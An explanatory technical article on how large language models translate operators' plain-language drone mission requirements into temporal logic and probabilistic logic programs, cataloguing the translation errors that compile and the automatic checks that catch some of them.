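# Translating operators' plain-language mission requirements into formal logic with large language models: errors and safeguards

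## How a plain-language requirement becomes a constraint a machine enforces

A formal specification states what a system must do in a language where every symbol has a fixed mathematical meaning. Engineers use formal specifications to verify hardware and software, and roboticists use them to compute routes and controllers that obey a rule by construction. Most people who set missions for drones and robots cannot write formal specifications. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, identify this lack of expertise and scale as the two main bottlenecks in applying formal methods. The most common remedy for the lack of expertise is now to have a large language model translate a rule stated in ordinary words into a formal specification.

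The operator is the person who sets the mission. A requirement is a rule in the operator's own words, and a constraint is its counterpart in formal logic. The translator is the language model together with its prompt and the software around it.

### From the sentence to the flight

Suppose an operator types "keep at least 50 m from buildings and return within 20 minutes" into a mission-planning program. The program puts this sentence in a prompt with instructions about the formal language and, usually, the names of the quantities and map features defined in the drone's software. The language model outputs a few lines in the formal language. A compiler then checks their grammar and converts them into a form other programs can process.

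The remaining steps don't need a language model. A solver, software that determines whether and how a set of constraints can be met, combines the constraint with a map and a model of how the drone moves. The planner turns the solver's answer into a trajectory, and the autopilot flies it.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) implements this whole chain for drones flying low over cities. Its planner represents the flight as a list of positions, velocities and accelerations at successive time steps, with linear equations of motion connecting each step to the next. It adds a yes-or-no variable for each part of the formula and passes the problem to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver returns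 a trajectory or reports that none exists. If none exists, a repair step loosens parts of the task but never the safety rules.

The example sentence could cause such a failure by itself. A drone that takes off from a yard beside a house starts its flight less than 50 m from a building. The operator presumably did not mean to forbid take-off, but the sentence makes no exception for it.

### The same rule in three notations

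Signal temporal logic (STL) is a logic for quantities that change over time, such as distance, speed or battery charge. Maler and Ničković describe it as an older real-time logic with numerical conditions added. In STL the example might read:

$$G_{[0,1200]}\,(d_{\text{building}} \ge 50)\;\wedge\;F_{[0,1200]}\,(d_{\text{home}} \le 2)$$

Read aloud, the formula is "always, from second 0 to second 1200, the distance to the nearest building is at least 50; and eventually, at some moment between second 0 and second 1200, the distance to home is at most 2." $G$ (for "globally") means "always", $F$ (for "finally") means "eventually", and the square brackets give the time window. The sign $\ge$ means "at least", $\le$ means "at most", and $\wedge$ means "and". The number 50 is a threshold, the value at which the condition switches between satisfied and violated.

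Much of this formula came from the translator rather than the operator. The translator chose metres and seconds as units, started the clock at take-off, and defined "return" as coming within 2 m of the launch point. It also made the clearance rule lapse after 20 minutes, so the rule does not cover a late drone that is still flying. Any translator has to make choices like these, and most of them are harmless.

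STL can also measure by what margin a trajectory satisfies a formula. Ping and colleagues write each numerical condition as a function that must not fall below zero, here $d_{\text{building}} - 50$. The score for "always" is the lowest value in the time window, the score for "eventually" is the highest, and the score for "and" is the lower of the scores of its two parts. A drone whose closest approach to a building is 62 m therefore scores 12 on the first half of the rule. If the translator had written 5 instead of 50, the same flight would score 57 and appear safer.

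A logic program puts the matter differently. It is a set of facts and if-then rules from which a solver derives what holds, and in a probabilistic logic program the facts carry probabilities. Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, use such programs in ProMis, a system that computes where a drone may fly. In that style the example becomes:

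```
permitted(X) :-
    distance(X, building) >= 50,
    return_time(X) =< 20.
```

The rule can be read aloud as "location X is permitted if the distance from X to the nearest building is at least 50 and the return time from X is at most 20." X stands for any location. The sign `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", `>=` means "at least", `=<` means "at most", and the full stop ends the rule. A semicolon would mean "or", and `\+` means "not". The part of the rule before `:-` is called the head, and the part after it is called the body.

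The solver also takes facts about the world, which can be uncertain. For example, Kohaut and colleagues write `0.25::over(x0, assembly_of_people)` to mean that there is a crowd below location x0 with probability 0.25. For measured quantities they write a distribution, such as `distance(x0, urban_area) ~ normal(100, 1)`, which puts the nearest urban area about 100 m from x0, with some uncertainty. The solver then computes, for each location, the probability that the rule holds there.

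This version changes the requirement. The operator wanted the drone to be home 20 minutes after take-off. A rule about locations doesn't track elapsed time, so `return_time(X) =< 20` means only that a drone at X could get home in 20 minutes. Unless the planner tracks time separately, a drone that hovers for an hour at a spot ten minutes from home satisfies the logic program but breaks the requirement.

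Much of the research uses a third notation, linear temporal logic (LTL), which dates from the 1970s and was designed for verifying computer programs. It has the operators `G` (always), `F` (eventually), `U` (until) and `X` (in the next state), along with `!` for "not", `&` for "and" and `->` for "if ... then". What it lacks is numbers. Its smallest parts are propositions, statements that are either true or false at each moment, so "at least 50 m from buildings" has to disappear inside a named proposition:

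```
(G clear_of_buildings) & (!time_up U home)
```

Read aloud, the formula is "always clear of buildings; and time is not up until the drone is home." The number 50 is now outside the formula, in what Schön and colleagues call a labelling function, which takes the vehicle's state, including its position and battery charge, and returns the list of propositions that are true in it. Their simulated mine rover has 36 propositions. One is `low_battery`, true below 30% of capacity, and three others act as clocks for deadlines of 30, 60 and 120 seconds.

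If engineers have put the correct 50 m into the labelling function, a language model cannot get that number wrong. But an operator who wants 80 m today has no proposition for it, just as the rover has no clock for a 45-second deadline. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise note that LTL suits discrete symbols and does not directly support reasoning about continuous signals. Testing a translator on LTL therefore shows whether it gets the logic right, but reveals little about whether it would copy a distance correctly.

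### What the planner's guarantee covers

Ping and colleagues reject letting a language model steer the drone directly, without a formula, in safety-critical flight because nobody can verify such a mapping or offer a formal guarantee for it. With a formula and a model of the vehicle, however, engineers can compute a controller that guarantees every trajectory from a given set of starting states satisfies the formula.

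In Ping and colleagues' notation, a translator $T$ turns the operator's sentence $\mathcal{L}$ into a constraint $\varphi = T(\mathcal{L})$, and the planner looks for a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$ such that $\mathbf{x} \models \varphi$, read "x satisfies phi". The planner's guarantee covers only $\varphi$, because $\mathcal{L}$ does not appear in that condition. The mathematics would be just as sound if $\varphi$ required the drone to stay *within* 50 m of buildings. The guarantee also depends on the map and the motion model, and in a planner that works in time steps it holds at those steps. Engineers can test maps and motion models against measurements, but the only record of what the operator meant is the sentence, and the operator often cannot read the formula to compare the two.

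### Valid text, wrong meaning

A syntax error is output that breaks the grammar of the formal language, such as a missing bracket. The compiler rejects it, so it never reaches the vehicle. Kohaut and colleagues point out that software can then send the error message back to the language model for another attempt. Some designs rule out syntax errors. Schön and colleagues' translator builds each formula from answers to multiple-choice questions, and every possible set of answers yields a syntactically valid formula.

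A semantic error is a valid constraint that allows a different set of behaviours from the one the operator intended. A difference in how two formulas are written does not prove such an error, because formulas that look different can be equivalent, meaning that exactly the same behaviours satisfy them. For example, `G !a` ("always not a") is equivalent to `!F a` ("not eventually a"). The table gives one example of each main kind of semantic error, mostly from the 50 m requirement.

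| Semantic error | Example of a faulty constraint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or unit | `distance(X, building) >= 5` | The drone may pass 5 m from a wall |
| Reversed comparison | `distance(X, building) =< 50` | The drone must stay close to buildings |
| "And" for "or" | "Over the park or near the road" becomes `over(X, park), distance(X, road) < 15` | The drone may fly only where park and road meet |
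| Omitted condition | The clearance rule alone, without the return | The drone never has to come home |
| Invented condition | An added `altitude < 120` | The planner rejects higher routes that the operator would have accepted |
| Wrong time scope | $F$ in place of $G$ before the clearance condition | Being 50 m away once is enough |
| Wrong variable | `distance(X, road) >= 50` | The drone avoids roads and ignores buildings |

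Numbers go wrong even when the translator has understood the sentence, because the formal text often needs a different number from the one the operator gave. Ye and colleagues mention the phrases "within half an hour", "10,000 ft" and "200 knots". In their example formula these appear as 1800 seconds, 3048 metres and 102.89 metres per second:

$$F_{[0,1800]}\,((\text{altitude} > 3048.0) \wedge (\text{speed} \ge 102.89))$$

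Each number in the formula is calculated, and none matches a number in the sentence.

Omissions can be hard to notice because the rest of the formula is correct. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six language models a requirement that only the user who starts a call may talk, while other users may only listen. The formulas often included the rule about talking or the rule about listening, but not both. Missing logic of this kind was the most common fault they recorded.

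They also found a subtler failure, in a requirement that permitted manual override except under two special conditions. One model wrote a plausible-sounding formula that meant, in effect, "if neither condition is active, override is permitted". This leaves override unrestricted when either condition is active, which is the situation the requirement was about. In logic, an "if ... then" statement, or implication, is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. When either condition is active, the "if" part is false, so the statement is true whether or not override is permitted. Newcomb and Ochoa advise people to inspect any formula containing an implication with particular care.

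A hallucinated constraint is a condition, number or operator that the requirement does not support, though it may look plausible. STL users often add an operator called *fall*, which is true only at the moment a quantity crosses below a threshold. Ye and colleagues warn against choosing it merely because a sentence contains a phrase like "drops below". For example, suppose a drone must turn back if its battery drops below 30%. If the rule uses *fall*, it never applies to a drone that takes off at 25%, because the battery never crosses the threshold.

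Errors of time scope often involve small words, especially "until". The instruction "stay out of the parking lot until you reach house 4" leaves unclear whether the drone must ever reach house 4. The ordinary `U` operator requires it to, while a variant called weak until also allows it to stay out of the parking lot forever without reaching the house. Even specialists differ on which to use. Schön and colleagues use the ordinary operator for this pattern, whereas an established catalogue they draw on uses the weak one. Definitions of the "until" symbol also differ. Ping and colleagues require the first condition to hold up to and including the moment the second becomes true, while Ye and colleagues allow it to stop holding at that moment. "Stay airborne until you are on the ground" is therefore impossible to satisfy under the first definition but can be satisfied under the second.

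A wrong variable is a failure of grounding, the step that links a word in the requirement to the right variable, place or map feature. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) gives the example "the sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle". The correct formula could be `G (q -> F s)` or `G (p -> F r)`, depending on what the letters stand for, so the paper's translator receives a list of the letters' meanings with every requirement.

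Some of these errors are easier to notice than others. If the translator copies "20 minutes" as 20 into a formula that counts in seconds, the solver will probably find no possible flight, and the operator learns that something is wrong. If it writes 5 m for 50 m, the problem becomes easier to solve and the planner returns a route without a warning. Errors that tighten a rule usually cause visible failures or odd detours, while errors that loosen it usually produce a normal-looking plan.

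### Older translators, and two ways to prepare a language model

Earlier systems avoided many of these errors by restricting what the operator could write. Some drone interfaces used hand-written grammars or matched keywords to predefined flight actions. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) describes NASA's requirements tool FRET, which accepts a restricted English with six fields in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. Software converts each sentence into temporal logic by fixed rules, but the writer has to know, for instance, that a sentence without a timing word means "eventually" and not "always". The developers found that new users needed help at first but became effective quite quickly.

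Language models accept freely worded requirements, but instructions or training must specify which formal language to produce. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples into the prompt without changing the model. Newcomb and Ochoa's prompt contained two examples, each pairing a requirement with its LTL formula.

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on pairs of requirements and correct constraints. Schön and colleagues fine-tuned small language models with low-rank adaptation, a common method that reduces the computing resources needed by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

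## A worked demonstration: a language model writes a drone's flight rules

ProMis (Probabilistic Mission Design) computes where a drone may fly when the map and the sensors are partly unreliable. Kohaut and colleagues originally wrote its rules by hand, but in their 2025 paper they had a language model write a set from an operator's description.

### From a map to uncertain distances

ProMis takes its map from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer project that often places buildings and roads a few metres from their true positions. To account for these errors, the software generates many slightly different maps by moving each feature at random. Kohaut and colleagues generated 50 such maps for one square kilometre of Darmstadt, with the error parameter set to 10 m in each direction.

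At each location, the software then measures the distance to the nearest building on each of the 50 maps and calculates the mean and variance. These define a normal distribution (a bell curve), which enters the program as a line such as `distance(x0, building) ~ normal(20, 0.5)`. For the relation `over`, the probability is the share of the maps in which it holds. If location x0 lies on a main road in 45 of the 50 maps, the program receives `0.9::over(x0, primary)`, where `primary` is OpenStreetMap's tag for a main road.

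A third relation, `change`, comes from satellite images. Kohaut and colleagues trained ChangeFormer, a vision model that compares an older image with a newer one, to mark construction sites and new buildings. It outputs a probability at each point, which becomes a line such as `0.15::change(x0)`. The model missed some construction sites in Darmstadt, but it also detected a building that was missing from OpenStreetMap. An operator can use this relation to keep the drone away from places where the map may be out of date.

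### From rules to a map of probabilities

The short example program in the paper ends with a rule called `landscape`, which a location X can satisfy in two ways. The first is `\+ change(X), distance(X, building) > 50`, meaning that nothing has changed there and the nearest building is more than 50 m away. The second is `over(X, park), distance(X, primary) < 15`, meaning that X is over a park and less than 15 m from a main road. A semicolon joins the two, and the comma binds more tightly, so each pair of conditions stays together without brackets. Every ProMis program must define `landscape`, because that is the clause the solver evaluates.

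The probability that the rules $c$ hold at location $\mathbf{x}$ is

$$P(c \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in M}\;\prod_{a \in A} P(a = m(a))$$

$A$ is the list of elementary statements in the program, such as "x is over a park". Each $m$ is one way of marking all of them true or false, and $M$ contains only the markings that make `landscape` true. The solver multiplies the probabilities of the statements within each marking and then adds up the products. For a measured quantity such as distance, it uses the share of the bell curve on the side of the threshold that meets the condition.

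The rule above has four elementary statements, which gives 16 markings, and seven of these satisfy it. Suppose that at some location the probability of no change is 0.85, of being more than 50 m from a building 0.6, of being over a park 0.8, and of being within 15 m of a main road 0.3. The seven products add up to about 0.63. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the statements are independent, which is a simplification because a misplaced road on the map would make both "over the road" and "distance to the road" wrong.

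ProMis repeats the calculation over a grid of locations and interpolates between them to produce a coloured map, which its developers call a probabilistic mission landscape. In the first ProMis paper, *Mission Design for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles using Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2023) suggest setting a minimum probability below which a place counts as closed. A planner can also use the probabilities directly. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2025) give each location on a route a weighted penalty of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the rules hold there, and add travel time. The penalty is close to zero where the rules almost certainly hold and rises steeply as $P$ approaches zero.

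### What the language model received

In ProMis, a public body supplies the law, the manufacturer supplies the vehicle's limits, and the operator adds rules for the mission. These rules may be stricter than the law but cannot override it. Kohaut and colleagues used a language model to write the operator's rules.

The model was DeepSeek, used without further training for the task. Its prompt contained one complete program written by an operator, an instruction to define the `landscape` clause, and a plain-language description of the mission. DeepSeek returned a program for a flight in Central Park. An earlier draft of the paper describes the same procedure with ChatGPT, but that prompt also included an instruction to use `distance` and `over` as in the example program.

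The example program in that draft covers an inner-city flight. It contains a weather forecast with a one-in-ten chance of fog, figures for the drone's battery and weight, and four rules. `vlos`, short for visual line of sight, requires that the operator can see the drone. It allows 250 m in fog and 500 m in clear air. `can_return` requires enough charge for the trip out and back. `permit` has the body `over(X, park); distance(X, primary) < 10`, which allows flight over parks or within 10 m of a main road. `landscape` combines these conditions with a weight limit.

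An example like this teaches the model the grammar and the names of the relations. It also gives the model specific numbers, which the group chose differently on different occasions. The limit for main roads is 10 m here and 15 m in the short program quoted earlier. The line-of-sight rule in *Towards Probabilistic Clearance, Explanation and Optimization* (2024) has a further limit of 50 m for clear nights. An operator who asks the drone to "stay near the main road" has given no distance, but the model has to write one after the `<` sign and could copy the 10 from the example. The draft acknowledges that distances chosen by the model might not match the operator's intentions, and that further exchanges with the operator might then be necessary.

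The numbers can also interact in ways that are hard to see in the text. The example program gives the battery a mean initial charge of 90 and a mean discharge of 0.2 per metre. At those values the drone can fly out and back only if it stays within 225 m of the operator, although someone looking for its range in the code would find 500. The battery rule is therefore tighter on average than either line-of-sight rule, even though it contains no distance limit.

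### Invented errors that compile

The errors below are illustrations. None comes from the Central Park program, and Kohaut and colleagues did not report observing any of them.

Suppose the operator wants the drone to stay more than 50 m from buildings. At one location, the distance to the nearest building has a mean of 30 m and a standard deviation of 5 m. The 50 m threshold is four standard deviations above the mean, so the rule holds there with a probability of about 0.00003, and the location is effectively closed to the drone.

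If the model writes 15 instead of 50, the threshold lies three standard deviations below the mean, and the rule holds with a probability of about 0.9987. This slip is believable because 50 feet is about 15 m and 15 is also the road distance in the paper's short program. If the model keeps the 50 but reverses the comparison, the probability is about 0.99997. All three programs compile. The table adds three more locations with the same standard deviation.

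| Mean distance to nearest building | `> 50` (as intended) | `> 15` (wrong number) | `< 50` (reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | below 0.00001 | 0.16 | above 0.99999 |
| 30 m | 0.00003 | 0.9987 | 0.99997 |
| 50 m | 0.5 | above 0.99999 | 0.5 |
| 70 m | 0.99997 | above 0.99999 | 0.00003 |

The reversed comparison inverts the whole map, closing open ground and opening the space beside walls, and an operator who knows the area would probably notice. The wrong number is harder to spot because its map agrees with the intended one over open ground and differs mainly in a band between about 15 and 50 m from buildings. In a town, that band may contain most of the places an operator would want to send the drone. If a planner uses $-\log P$ (natural logarithm, before any weighting) as a penalty, the wrong number would reduce the penalty at the 30 m location from about 10.4 to about 0.001.

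The project page for Honda Research Institute Europe's *ProMis* describes the high-probability areas, shown in blue, as "safe to fly". But the software computes the probability that the encoded rules hold. With a threshold of 15 m, the location 30 m from a building would be blue, so the operator would get no warning from the colour.

A wrong punctuation mark can cause as serious an error as a wrong number. In the first alternative of the short program, `\+ change(X), distance(X, building) > 50`, the comma means that both conditions must hold. At the same location, if the probability of change is 0.15, the probability that both hold is about 0.00003. Replacing the comma with a semicolon makes either condition sufficient and raises the probability to 0.85. The drone would then be allowed to fly close to a building because nobody has built anything new there.

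Even the right punctuation can go in the wrong place. Suppose the model adds the building rule at the end of `permit`:

```
permit(X) :- over(X, park); distance(X, primary) < 10,
             distance(X, building) > 50.
```

The operator meant the requirement to stay 50 m from buildings to apply everywhere. Because the comma binds more tightly than the semicolon, the requirement applies only to the alternative about roads, so a drone over the park may fly right up to a building. Brackets around the first two conditions would fix the rule.

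Something similar happens if the model leaves the example program as it is and adds `landscape(X) :- distance(X, building) > 50.` on a new line. In a logic program, two rules with the same head are alternatives, as if joined by a semicolon, so this rule allows the drone anywhere more than 50 m from a building, whatever the line of sight, weight or battery charge. To a reader without training, the new line looks like one more restriction.

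The model can also disable a ban by using the wrong name. A condition that begins with `\+` is true when the solver cannot derive the statement after it. If the data contain `0.25::over(x0, assembly_of_people)`, the condition `\+ over(X, assembly_of_people)` holds at x0 with probability 0.75. If the model instead writes `\+ over(X, crowd)` and no fact in the program contains `crowd`, the solver can never derive `over(X, crowd)`, so the condition holds everywhere and the ban on flying over people has no effect.

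### Correcting the program

Sending error messages back to the language model helps only with syntax errors. For semantic errors, Kohaut and colleagues propose fine-tuning a model for the task and having the operator and the model work on the program together over several rounds, but the Central Park demonstration includes neither.

Such a dialogue helps only if the operator has something they can judge. Most operators can't check a `\+`, but they know where the houses are, so the map may be more useful to them than the code. A combined map can hide errors, though. In the example program, the battery rule excludes most places beyond 225 m, so a faulty building rule would barely change the map there. ProMis can also draw a separate map for each rule, as its developers did for the inner-city flight, which should make an error in one rule easier to find.

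Speed also matters, because every revision needs a new map. Kohaut and colleagues warned in the first ProMis paper that this kind of step-by-step mission design might need faster computation. In their later timings, sampling the randomised maps took the most time. Sampling depends on the map, not the rule, so changing 15 back to 50 shouldn't require repeating it.

*NEUROSYMLAND*, a system that helps drones choose landing sites, already uses a dialogue of roughly this kind. According to *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), OpenAI's o3 model drafts probabilistic rules before deployment, using experts' constraints, the existing rules and labelled landing examples. The developers run each draft in simulation. When experts find a missing constraint, an overly strict proximity threshold or rules that interact badly, they explain the problem in ordinary language and the model revises its draft. The model also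 translates the rules that fired into plain language for the experts to inspect. The drone then flies with a fixed set of validated rules, without consulting a language model.

This is encouraging, but the conditions are easier than those a drone operator faces with a new mission. The people giving feedback are experts, and the labelled landing sites let them see when a rule gives the wrong answer. An operator who has just typed a requirement has no labelled examples of where the drone should and shouldn't go.

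### How much one program can tell

The Central Park program shows that a general-purpose model with one example in its prompt can write a program for ProMis. One success can't show how often the model would get the rules right, because a model that is right 35% of the time could produce the same result as one that is right 99% of the time.

The nearest comparison for estimating a success rate is a test of translation into Prolog, the older logic-programming language from which ProMis's notation descends. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) gave language models 20 real traffic rules. Direct translation produced correct programs for 60% of them. The figure rose to 75% with a longer prompt that led the model through the roles in the sentence, the unstated parts of the scene and the logical structure before it wrote any code. Translating through Logical English, a restricted form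 of English, gave 55%.

These figures are rough because the test had only 20 rules. The gap between 60% and 75% is three rules, and a score of 75% is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 91%. Traffic law also differs from an operator's account of a single flight. Even so, the best of the three methods got a quarter of the rules wrong, which is reason enough not to infer a general success rate from one good program.

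The group's own flight experiments leave the question open. In *The Constitutional Controller*, Kohaut and colleagues say that rules may come from experts or a language model, but for the flights they defined the rules themselves. They flew a palm-sized quadcopter over a table-top course with coloured blocks, some of which it had to avoid, and compared ProMis with a newer system. With ProMis, the drone crashed on 11 of 45 flights, all among the 15 at the highest speed. With the newer system, it flew under the same rules and never crashed. The newer system had learned how far the drone strays from its planned path at each speed, which ProMis doesn't take into account.

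## What automatic checks can detect without knowing the operator's intent

Software can check a constraint before the planner uses it. Engineers designed most of the available checks for requirements that people had formalised by hand. For instance, *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) describes checks for consistency, redundancy and completeness that need no model of the system under development.

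Suppose an operator wants a drone to stay at least 50 m from buildings during a 20-minute flight, at a site whose owner has set a fixed minimum of 30 m. On three separate occasions the translator gets the sentence wrong and writes one of these constraints, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest building:

$$G_{[0,1200]}(d \ge 35) \qquad\quad G_{[0,1200]}(d \ge 5) \qquad\quad G_{[0,1200]}(d < 50)$$

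### Grammar, names and types

A parser tries to build a tree from the constraint using the rules of the formal language, and reports a syntax error if it can't. All three constraints parse, because the rules allow both 5 and 50.

The next check compares the names in the constraint with the system's vocabulary. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) describes how compilers do this for programs. A symbol table lists each variable with its type, and looking up a name that isn't in the table returns "invalid". Other rules determine the type of an expression from the types of its parts. In the paper's example language, adding a whole number to a decimal gives a decimal, while adding text to a number is invalid.

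The same method would reject `over(X, park) > 50`, which compares a yes-or-no statement with a number. It would also reject the condition `over(X, crowd)` in a ProMis program whose vocabulary contains only `assembly_of_people`. If the table also records the range of each variable, the software can reject a battery level of 300%. Invented names are common enough to make checking for them worthwhile. Quansah and Bonnah report that general-purpose language models frequently used propositions that were not on the list they were given.

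However, the checks don't detect a wrong name if that name exists. For example, `distance(X, road)` has the same type as `distance(X, building)`. The three faulty constraints also pass, since each compares a distance with a plausible number.

### Satisfiability and vacuity

A satisfiability check determines whether at least one behaviour could satisfy a formula. *STLSat* (Zamponi, Lammel and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this for signal temporal logic (STL). One of its methods starts with the whole formula at time 0 and splits it into smaller obligations. "Always" produces an obligation for the present moment and carries the rest forward. "Eventually" opens two branches, one where the condition holds now and one where it must hold later. The tool closes a branch when its obligations contradict each other, for example if the distance must be at least 50 and below 30 at the same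 moment. If every branch closes, the formula is unsatisfiable. Otherwise, the tool can construct an example of a behaviour that satisfies it.

All three faulty constraints are satisfiable. A drone that stays 40 m from the nearest building for the whole flight satisfies all of them but breaks the operator's rule.

The checking software can also have faults. Two of STLSat's developers had worked on an earlier tool, STLTree, which skipped moments when nothing was expected to change. They later found that it accepted a formula requiring a value to be negative from second 3 to second 5 and non-negative at second 5, which is impossible. STLTree had jumped from second 3 to second 5 and mistakenly moved the second requirement to second 7.

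Vacuity is the opposite problem: the constraint, or part of it, holds trivially. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise requirements. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds a vehicle's speed $v$ goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A respondent wrote

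$$F_{[0,30]}\big((v > 100) \rightarrow G_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\big)$$

Every possible drive satisfies this formula. If the speed is 100 or less at some moment in the first 30 seconds, the "if" part is false at that moment and the implication is true. If the speed is above 100 throughout those 30 seconds, the "then" part is true at the start. Replacing the arrow with "and" would have given the intended meaning. Software finds such formulas by checking whether their negation is unsatisfiable.

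Dokhanchi and colleagues' software looks for parts of a formula that have no effect by replacing one condition at a time with "false" and testing whether the original formula implies the altered one. This test has to account for how thresholds relate. A speed above 100 is also above 80, but a solver can't use that fact if it represents the two conditions as unrelated symbols. The software therefore divides the scale into bands that don't overlap and rewrites "above 80" as "between 80 and 100, or above 100". The same problem arises when checking distance rules in LTL with propositions such as `clear_by_50` and `clear_by_30`.

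The three faulty constraints pass the vacuity check because each excludes some flights. A drone 2 m from a wall violates the first two, and a drone 60 m from a wall violates the third. A constraint with a threshold of 0 m would fail the check if the checker is told that distances cannot be negative.

Some constraints are vacuous only for a particular system. *Consistency Checking of Functional Requirements* (Vuotto, 2018) gives the example "every message is eventually received", which holds trivially if nobody sends a message. Dokhanchi and colleagues catch these cases by checking whether the "if" part of a rule ever became true in recorded behaviour. This check would expose the battery rule that uses *fall*, which never applies to a drone taking off at 25%.

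Quansah and Bonnah measured how many errors three of these checks catch. Of the formulas their translator got wrong, 8.7% failed to parse, 12.3% were unsatisfiable and 7.4% were trivially true. The other 71.6% passed all three checks. The same paper reports that 86.2% of all outputs passed, which implies that the checks caught a smaller share of the errors, about 19%. In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that passed, the most common fault was incorrect grouping, such as `(p U q) -> r` where the requirement meant `p U (q -> r)`.

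### Conflicts with other constraints

A conflict check joins the new constraint to the existing ones with "and", then tests whether the combination is satisfiable. Zamponi and colleagues demonstrate this with three rules for an irrigation controller:

- At every moment, the flow must reach 50 litres per minute at some point between 10 and 40 time units later.
- Whenever the flow reaches 50, it must drop below 5 within 10 time units and stay there for another 30.
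- The flow must always stay below 100.

Each rule looks reasonable on its own, but the first two conflict. If a low period begins at time $s$, it lasts until $s+30$, but the first rule, applied at time $s-10$, requires a high flow at some point in that interval. STLSat found the contradiction in under a second and identified these two rules as its source. Such a subset of conflicting rules is called an unsatisfiable core.

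In the drone example, all three faulty constraints are compatible with the rule that the drone must return within 20 minutes. If the checker also has the launch position, and the launch pad is 80 m from the nearest building, it rejects "less than 50 m" because the drone violates that constraint at second 0. If the pad is 20 m from a house, however, the checker rejects the correct 50 m constraint and accepts the faulty 5 m one.

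When a solver reports a conflict, it doesn't show whether the translation or the requirements are at fault. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. When they reworded the second as "no request shall be granted", the model wrote that no request would ever occur. The solver reported a conflict before and after the rewording, but the second conflict came from the mistranslation, which a person could discover only by reading the unsatisfiable core. With two other wordings, one version of the system translated each requirement correctly but joined the formulas with "or". The combined formula is satisfiable if any of its parts is, so the solver could no longer detect the real contradiction.

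### A fixed minimum rule

The site owner's minimum can be written once, by an expert, as $\psi = G_{[0,1200]}(d \ge 30)$. The software then tests whether the translator's constraint $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, meaning that every behaviour allowed by $\varphi$ also obeys $\psi$. Zamponi and colleagues show how to reduce this to a satisfiability check:

$$\varphi \text{ entails } \psi \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \varphi \wedge \neg\psi \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

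Here $\neg\psi$ means the drone comes closer than 30 m at some moment. No flight can do that while always staying at least 35 m away, so the 35 m constraint passes. A flight at a constant 20 m satisfies "at least 5 m" but violates the 30 m minimum, so the 5 m constraint fails. The same flight also satisfies "less than 50 m", so that constraint fails too. The satisfiability check must come first, because a contradictory constraint allows no behaviour and therefore entails everything.

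| Check | At least 35 m | At least 5 m | Less than 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Names and types | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Satisfiability | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Vacuity | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Conflict with the return rule | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the check includes the launch position |
| 30 m minimum | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A planner could instead enforce the site rule alongside the translator's output. The drone would then stay at least 30 m from buildings even if the translator wrote 5 m, but an operator who had asked for 50 m would get only 30 m, without a warning. A redundancy check would reveal the problem, because the site rule already guarantees the translated constraint of "at least 5 m".

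An entailment check catches only errors that loosen a constraint below the minimum, and only for quantities that the minimum covers. The next table assumes that the 30 m rule is the only minimum and that a flight is possible in each case.

| Error | Checks that can catch it | Example that passes every check |
|---|---|---|
| Broken grammar | Parsing, always | None |
| Undefined name | Names and types, always | None |
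| Wrong number or unit | Conflict, if nothing can meet it; minimum rule, if it is too loose | 35 m instead of 50 m |
| Reversed comparison | Conflict; minimum rule, if it covers that quantity | "Within 15 m of a main road" becomes "more than 15 m" |
| "And" for "or" | Satisfiability or conflict, if the parts exclude each other | "Over the park or near the road" becomes "over the park and near the road" |
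| Omitted condition | Minimum rule, if it includes the condition | The return home is missing |
| Invented condition | Conflict, if it blocks the mission | An added ceiling of 120 m |
| Wrong time scope | Vacuity; minimum rule | "Always over the park" becomes "eventually over the park" |
| Wrong variable | Types, if the variable is of another kind; minimum rule | "Near a main road" becomes "near a railway" |

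### Ruling out syntax errors in advance

A translator can also apply the grammar while it writes. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, scoring every token in their vocabulary at each step. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) add a program that tracks the state of an LTL parser as the formula grows. The program sets the score of every token that cannot legally come next to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. This leaves between 1 and 20 choices at each step, compared with 32,182 for an unrestricted model of the same type. For example, after `G` the model may write a proposition, another operator or an opening bracket, but not a closing bracket.

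English and colleagues' method guarantees grammatical formulas, but not every implementation does. Andresel and colleagues used a tool called SynCode, with the grammar in the prompt, and got valid formulas between 15.7% and 97.1% of the time, depending on the model. They note that SynCode does not always guarantee a complete, correct result.

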